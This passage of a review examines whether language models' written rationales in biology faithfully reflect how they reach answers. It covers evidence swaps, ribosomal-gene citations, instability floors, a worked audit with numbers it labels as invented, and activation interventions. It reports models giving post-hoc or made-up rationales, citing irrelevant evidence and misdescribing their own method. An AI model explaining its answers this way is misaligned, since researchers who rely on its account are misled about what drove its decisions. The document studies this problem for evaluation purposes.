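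In one case the explanation followed the domain list and named a DNA-recognition module, while the model's list of functions followed GO-GPT's predictions and contained no term for DNA binding. This mismatch is nearly the most telling result an evidence swap can produce. An explanation may mention evidence that the model overrules, provided it gives a reason, but the researchers searched the text for particular entries and phrases, which could not show whether the model had given one.

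The developers offer different evidence that the explanations reflect the protein. In a language model, attention weights determine how much each earlier part of the text contributes to the next token. In the BioReason-Pro preprint, Fallahpour and colleagues examined these weights for eEFSec, a protein that helps cells insert the unusual amino acid selenocysteine into other proteins. The model correctly named a partner, SBP2, that was not in the prompt. Just before it wrote the name, its attention was concentrated on a domain that, in an experimentally determined structure, touches the RNA that brings the two proteins together. Arc Institute concludes that the model "was looking at the right evidence".

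Attention of this kind suggests that information from that region reached the model, consistent with the many answers that changed after shuffling. It doesn't show that the region led to the name SBP2. The prompt also listed two domains specific to selenocysteine, and a model trained on text about selenocysteine could infer the partner from those. Shuffling only that region's sequence, with the text unchanged, would test whether the name came from the sequence or the text.

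Another of the preprint's experiments tests the effect of changing an input, although the developers ran it to explore the model's limits. They gave the model an artificial protein, EvoAcr1, which has no known relatives or domains, and changed only the organism named in the prompt. When the label was *E. coli*, the model described a ribosomal protein. It described a repressor that binds DNA for one specific *E. coli* strain and a membrane protein that acts on a host for another. When the label was human, it described a factor that starts protein production. GO-GPT's predictions varied in the same way, so the label may have affected the explanations mainly through those predictions. A reader who saw only one of the explanations could not tell how much it depended on the label.

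The version without reinforcement learning also generated made-up domain entries for short protein fragments and described detailed mechanisms based on them. The version with reinforcement learning never did this for the fragments and instead reported that it recognised no domains.

Twenty-seven biologists compared the model's output for 162 proteins with entries in UniProt, a curated database. They rated the output of the version without reinforcement learning as equal or better in 79% of cases. Arc Institute reports this as a preference for the model, but the figure includes ties. Like other expert ratings, it does not measure whether the explanations reflect the evidence the model was given. The preprint leaves open whether the model has learned biological reasoning or a sophisticated imitation of it.

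### Cell2Sentence-Scale: marker genes and ribosomal genes

Cell2Sentence-Scale uses the gene list it is given. Fang and colleagues identified marker genes, which are much more active in one cell type than in others. They then removed from a cell's list either all the markers of its type or the same number of other genes with similar activity.

| Model size | Full list | Markers removed | Other genes removed |
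|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 36.6% | 14.0% | 36.3% |
| 27 billion parameters | 44.6% | 12.7% | 44.6% |

The markers account for most of the accuracy, and the larger model depends on them more. Unlike in BioReason, better performance here came with greater use of the biological data.

The researchers then asked the larger model to name the type of each of 2,000 cells and list the genes that supported its choice. Its rationales cited about 65 genes on average, nearly all of them from the input. But between 63% and 85% of the cited genes, depending on the set of cells, encode parts of the ribosome, which makes proteins in every cell type. Only 10.6% were markers of the correct type, fewer than the 16.2% that a random selection from the input would contain.

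The first few genes were more relevant. When the model was right, 35.2% of the first five genes were markers, compared with 19.9% for a random selection. In 452 cases where it named the wrong type from the same set of cells, 24.2% of the first five were markers of that type, compared with 9.9% by chance. These genes may have led the model to the wrong answer, or it may have picked them to fit a choice it had already made, since it gives the cell type before the reasons.

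Randomising the order of the gene list lowered the ribosomal share of cited genes by only 6.6 percentage points, which suggests that the model wasn't simply copying the top of the list, where ribosomal genes tend to appear because they are very active. When the prompt asked for at most ten markers and excluded ribosomal genes, the model still cited about 62 genes, 70% of them ribosomal. Adding an example of a good answer reduced accuracy from 40% to 18% and didn't make the cited genes more relevant.

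Most of the genes credited in the rationales therefore probably had little to do with the answer. Removing only the ribosomal genes would test this directly. The existing comparison removed a broader group of genes with activity similar to that of the markers, and measured accuracy rather than how many individual answers changed.

Adding a request for a rationale to an otherwise identical prompt also changed the predicted cell type for 18.2% of the cells. Accuracy fell from 45% to 41%, as 140 right answers became wrong and 57 wrong ones became right. The model writes the cell type before the rationale, so the rationale's text can't have caused these changes. For those cells, the rationale explains a different prediction from the one the model would have made without the request.

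## How far input-change tests can be trusted

Nearly all the evidence about biological rationales comes from changing a model's input and comparing its answers and rationales before and after. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that such tests do not suit language models' explanations of their own answers. They are not defending the explanations, which they call highly plausible but questionably faithful. Their complaint is that the tests rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020:

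- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

They argue that language models break all three assumptions. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, change its answer when a comma is removed, or ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training.

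Barez and colleagues have an equally low opinion of chains of thought as explanations, but they base it largely on input-change tests and want more of them. If the tests are unsound, their case weakens too. Herrewijnen and colleagues also need testing. They want researchers to judge explanations partly by how well they support people's decisions, but they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

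### Knowledge the model already has

A cancer biologist who saw a table implying that A375 cells resist trametinib would probably doubt the table, so a model that keeps its answer when given such a table may be right to do so.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, work out when it would be. Suppose the supplied text and the model's memory disagree and one of them is right. Then

odds that the text is right = prior odds × strength of the evidence

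When a supplied text conflicts with a model's memory, the prior odds that the text is right depend on how often such texts are right in these conflicts. For example, suppose a supplied table is right three times as often as memory when they conflict. Suppose also that the model gives the same remembered answer in every repeat, which happens six times as often when memory is right. The odds for the table are then 3 × 1/6, or 1 to 2, so the model should keep its remembered answer. A flip rate of 100% is therefore not the ideal result of an evidence swap. In a test of 13 existing methods for handling such conflicts, none did well both when the supplied text was right and when it was wrong.

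This argument defends the model's answer but not its explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if an explanation credits particular parts of the input, and the prediction stays the same when those parts are hidden, one can take this as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. The test would not count against a model that wrote "this table suggests resistance, but A375 cells are known to respond", because that explanation attributes the prediction to prior knowledge rather than to the table.

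Experimenters can also tell the model which source to use. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) points out that following a document is correct in some tasks and wrong in others. This instruction may not be enough, because *Task Matters* (2025) found that models still relied on memory when they were not supposed to.

### When either source would be enough

In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is removed, so a test that removes one cause at a time misses both. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies this problem to the components of neural networks. Barez and colleagues describe similar redundancy in reasoning. A model may get 12 as the square root of 144 from memory, by calculation and by analogy with similar problems,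 so deleting a written step leaves the answer unchanged.

An enrichment table and a remembered drug response can be redundant. A model might use the table to reach its answer, yet give the same answer from memory when the table is deleted. The concession by Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore goes a little too far when applied to deletion tests.

Mueller recommends removing several causes together, and also adding causes. One way to add a data table without also drawing on the model's memory is to attach the data to a cell line with an invented name. The accompanying table shows what different combinations of supplied data and memory would produce.

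| How the model uses the sources | Table deleted | Opposing table swapped in | Table given for an invented cell line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table first, memory as a fallback | No change | Answer follows the table | Answer follows the table |
| Either is enough, but memory prevails in a conflict | No change | No change | Answer follows the table |
| Memory only | No change | No change | Answer ignores the table |

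The second and third rows differ only in the last column, and that column shows what the model can do with a table, which may differ from what it did in the original case. Measuring the probability of each answer would also help. Mueller notes that causes inside a network usually add up, so removing one lowers the answer's probability even if the answer stays the same. Mueller also notes that nobody had yet shown truly simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model.

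### Inputs that no experiment would produce

Deleting words can leave a text so odd that the model refuses to answer, and text written for a test may contain patterns that a model can exploit. Barez and colleagues favour input-change tests but share this concern about paraphrased reasoning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness using only changes of a kind that the model met in training. Few of the biological experiments could be shown to meet this standard.

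Explanations can still be unfaithful when the changes are more realistic. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a separate language model wrote the altered questions. On one medical exam question, the explanations from both models tested often left out the patient's mental status on arrival, although changing it had a relatively large effect on their answers.

Biologists can use real evidence from another case, as Fang and colleagues did with their conflicting inputs. The combination of case and evidence may still be impossible, as in V2G's controls, which paired one gene with another gene's evidence. A useful control would be a table from another case that supports the original answer. This table would be as out of place under the name A375 as an opposing table, so if it changes far fewer answers, the mismatch can't be the main cause of the changes seen with the opposing table.

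### Answers that vary between runs

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical model ten times on each of 16 invented patients and compared every pair of runs. The model's decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons, although the input was identical. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

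They call this rate the instability floor. For a yes-or-no decision, they show that

expected flip rate = average floor of the two inputs + δ²

where δ is the change in the probability of a yes. Suppose a new table raises the probability of "sensitive" from 0.5 to 0.6. The floors are 0.50 and 0.48, so the expected flip rate is 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50. A real effect of ten percentage points has almost disappeared. A flip rate close to the floor is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored its input.

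The direction in which answers change is more informative than how many change. Random changes go both ways equally often, whereas a table supporting the other option should move answers mostly towards that option. Turning off random sampling also helps, but one hosted model still gave different answers to the same input. Estimating the floor, the number of answers that change even when the input doesn't, also takes several repeats. *Exact on Paper* (2026) compared three restarts of the same system and found that 25 to 62 answers differed, depending on the pair.

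### Routes that the rationale does not describe

The KEGG database has a pathway called "EGFR tyrosine kinase inhibitor resistance". If a swap puts it at the top of a table, a model might answer "resistant" because of the last word in the pathway's name, then explain how cells bypass a blocked receptor. The rationale would change along with the answer but would still misstate why the model gave that answer.

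Barez and colleagues distinguish between causal and faithful chains of thought. A chain of thought is causal if changing its steps changes the answer, but it is faithful only if the relevant steps of the computation also appear in it. They cite work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model internally combined a rough estimate with something like a lookup table, but when asked for its method, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

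*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* offers a partial reply from hint experiments. It splits the effect of a hint on p, the probability of the hinted answer, into two parts:

direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

The model wrote the old reasoning without the hint and the new reasoning with it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models, so part of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning even though the reasoning did not mention the professor.

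The same method would work for tables if the model gives its rationale before its answer. Researchers would pair the old table with the new rationale, and the new table with the old rationale. If the answer follows the table regardless of the rationale, the table is not affecting the answer through the rationale. If the answer follows the rationale, the wording could still misdescribe what mattered, and researchers would have to test possible influences one at a time, for example by replacing the pathway's title with a code while keeping its genes.

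### A worked audit with invented numbers

All the numbers in this audit are invented. Each of the 160 questions asks whether a named cell line is sensitive or resistant to a named drug. The prompt contains the question and one enrichment table, and the model's rationale always cites the table's top pathway. We replace each table with a real one that comes from another cell line, supports the opposite answer, and has a different top pathway. We count a rationale as changed if it cites the new top pathway.

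| | Answer changed | Answer unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rationale changed** | 38 (23.8%) | 112 (70.0%) | 150 (93.8%) |
| **Rationale unchanged** | 2 (1.3%) | 8 (5.0%) | 10 (6.3%) |
| **Total** | 40 (25.0%) | 120 (75.0%) | 160 |

Published scoring methods would give very different results on this table. The mention rate used in the hint studies covers only the 40 changed answers, and 38 of their rationales, or 95%, cite the new evidence. A score described in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) counts a failure only when the answer changes and the explanation omits the reason. Here that gives 1 − 2/160, or 98.8%. According to that paper, the score stays high when few answers change, because unchanged answers can never count as failures. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts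 a success when the explanation mentions a change that affected the decision or omits one that did not. Here that gives (38 + 8)/160, or 28.8%. The gap comes almost entirely from the 112 cases in which only the rationale changed.

We also run each original prompt a second time, and 13 answers change (8.1%). Subtracting these from the 40 leaves 27, so the swap itself changed roughly 17% of the answers. This is only an estimate, because it uses a single repeat and assumes that answers to the new tables are equally stable.

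In 38 cases, both the rationale and the answer changed. These cases are consistent with faithful rationales, but about 12 of them could be random changes (13 × 150/160). There is also no sign that the two changes are linked, since we would expect 37.5 such cases (150 × 40/160) if they were independent. However, only ten rationales stayed the same, so we could easily miss a real link.

**Only the rationale changed (112).** These cases are the strongest evidence against the rationales. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. An observer who believed the original rationales would have expected the answers to switch with the tables, and would have been wrong in most cases. Redundant evidence might justify an original rationale, since the first table did support the answer, but it can't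 justify a new rationale that presents evidence for "resistant" as the reason for "sensitive".

**Only the answer changed (2).** Random variation alone could produce two such cases, so they tell us nothing about hidden use of the table.

In 8 cases, neither the prediction nor the explanation changed. The model may have answered from memory and said so, or it may have said the new table showed a pathway that was no longer in it. The count doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

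### Adding names-only runs and a check of each claim

Next we delete the table and ask the 160 questions with only the names of the drug and the cell line. Suppose the model gives its original answer in 104 of the 112 cases where only the rationale changed. Those answers then most likely come from memory, although a preference for the first option would produce the same result unless we reversed the options. In the other eight cases, the model gives one answer with either table and the opposite answer without a table. Something about having a table affects the answer in those cases, but evidently not which pathway is at the top.

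In the 38 cases where both changed, the names-only answer must match one of the two earlier answers, because there are only two options. So unless the change was random, one of the two tables moved the model away from the answer it would have given without a table. This is good evidence that tables can influence this model, though they usually don't.

The last step is to compare each claim in the 112 new rationales with the new table. Suppose the results are as follows:

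- In 22 cases, the rationale acknowledges that the table supports the opposite answer and says why the model is keeping its own. These may well be faithful.
- In 60, it describes the table correctly but presents it as support for the unchanged answer.
- In 30, it misstates the table, for instance by listing a MAPK gene that is absent.

The 30 misstatements may still be faithful, because a model that misread the table could have based its answer on the misreading. Its rationale would then be false and ungrounded, but it would reflect how the model reached its answer. The cases that give the clearest evidence of unfaithful rationales therefore fall from 112 to 60, or 37.5% of the sample. A bad inference might have produced the answer even in those 60, but memory is the simpler explanation where the model gives the same answer without any table.

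A test that checked only grounding could have passed the 60, because they quoted their tables accurately, and failed the 30. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of clinical questions, also recommends separate scores for whether the cited facts support an answer and whether the model can identify a realistic change that would make a different answer more appropriate.

### Measurements inside the model

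Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that some questions can't be answered by testing only inputs and outputs. For example, if a cue changes an answer and the later explanation doesn't mention it, the text can be the same whether or not the cue influenced the explanation. Several studies from 2026 therefore measure or alter activations, the numbers a model computes for each token.

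Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared such a test with text editing. Their prompts listed facts about invented words, and the model had to look up two to six of them in sequence and write down each step. They changed one fact in a second copy of the prompt, so that one step named a different word and implied a different final answer. They then copied the activations for that step into the original run without changing its text. With Qwen3-4B, the answer switched to the implied one 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the activations at a random position. Editing the written step switched it 88.2% of the time. The gap between the two methods was largest, at 20 percentage points, on the shortest and easiest problems.

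They conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps, and that its results are best treated as upper bounds. But part of the gap between the two tests may be due to a weakness in the internal test. Copying the activations for the changed fact itself should switch nearly all the answers, but it switched only 83%.

Internal measurements can also show when an answer becomes available. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), classifiers could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its activations well before the chain of thought revealed it on MMLU's general exam questions, but there was almost no lead on GPQA's harder science questions. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) altered the activations that predicted the answer before any reasoning had begun. This changed the models' answers, and some models then wrote chains of thought with invented facts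 or conclusions that did not follow. The audit suggests something similar about the 60 cases, where the model seems to reach the answer first and then fit the rationale to it.

A model may not have settled on an answer that can be read early. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that the answer a model would give if stopped usually became reliably correct only near the end of its reasoning. Similarity between internal states is also a poor guide. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a chain of thought, then removed them to see how far the answer's probability fell. A high overlap made a large fall only 8% more likely, and some features that mattered never appeared in the text.

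Tests on a model's internal activations need controls as strict as those for tests that change the prompt. Eftekharizadeh added an expert's opinion that favoured a wrong option, which raised the share of answers choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. In one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, the activations revealed almost perfectly which option the expert had named, and erasing that information measurably affected the explanation. But erasing a direction fitted to scrambled labels had an effect 61% to 76% as large. The test therefore did not settle whether the explanation drew on the expert's opinion, which could have influenced it through another internal route.

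Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, Wang and colleagues, and Eftekharizadeh all intervened on open models with at most nine billion parameters, and none of them used enrichment tables. Outsiders can't run such tests on models whose weights are private. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) also notes that tracing a full computation through a long chain of thought is resource-intensive. But the audit could include an intervention test for an open model. We would copy the activations for the top row of the opposing table into the original run and see whether the answer switches, then do the same with a table from another cell line that supports the original answer. If only the opposing table's activations switched the answer, the content of that row would have influenced it, whatever the rationale said.
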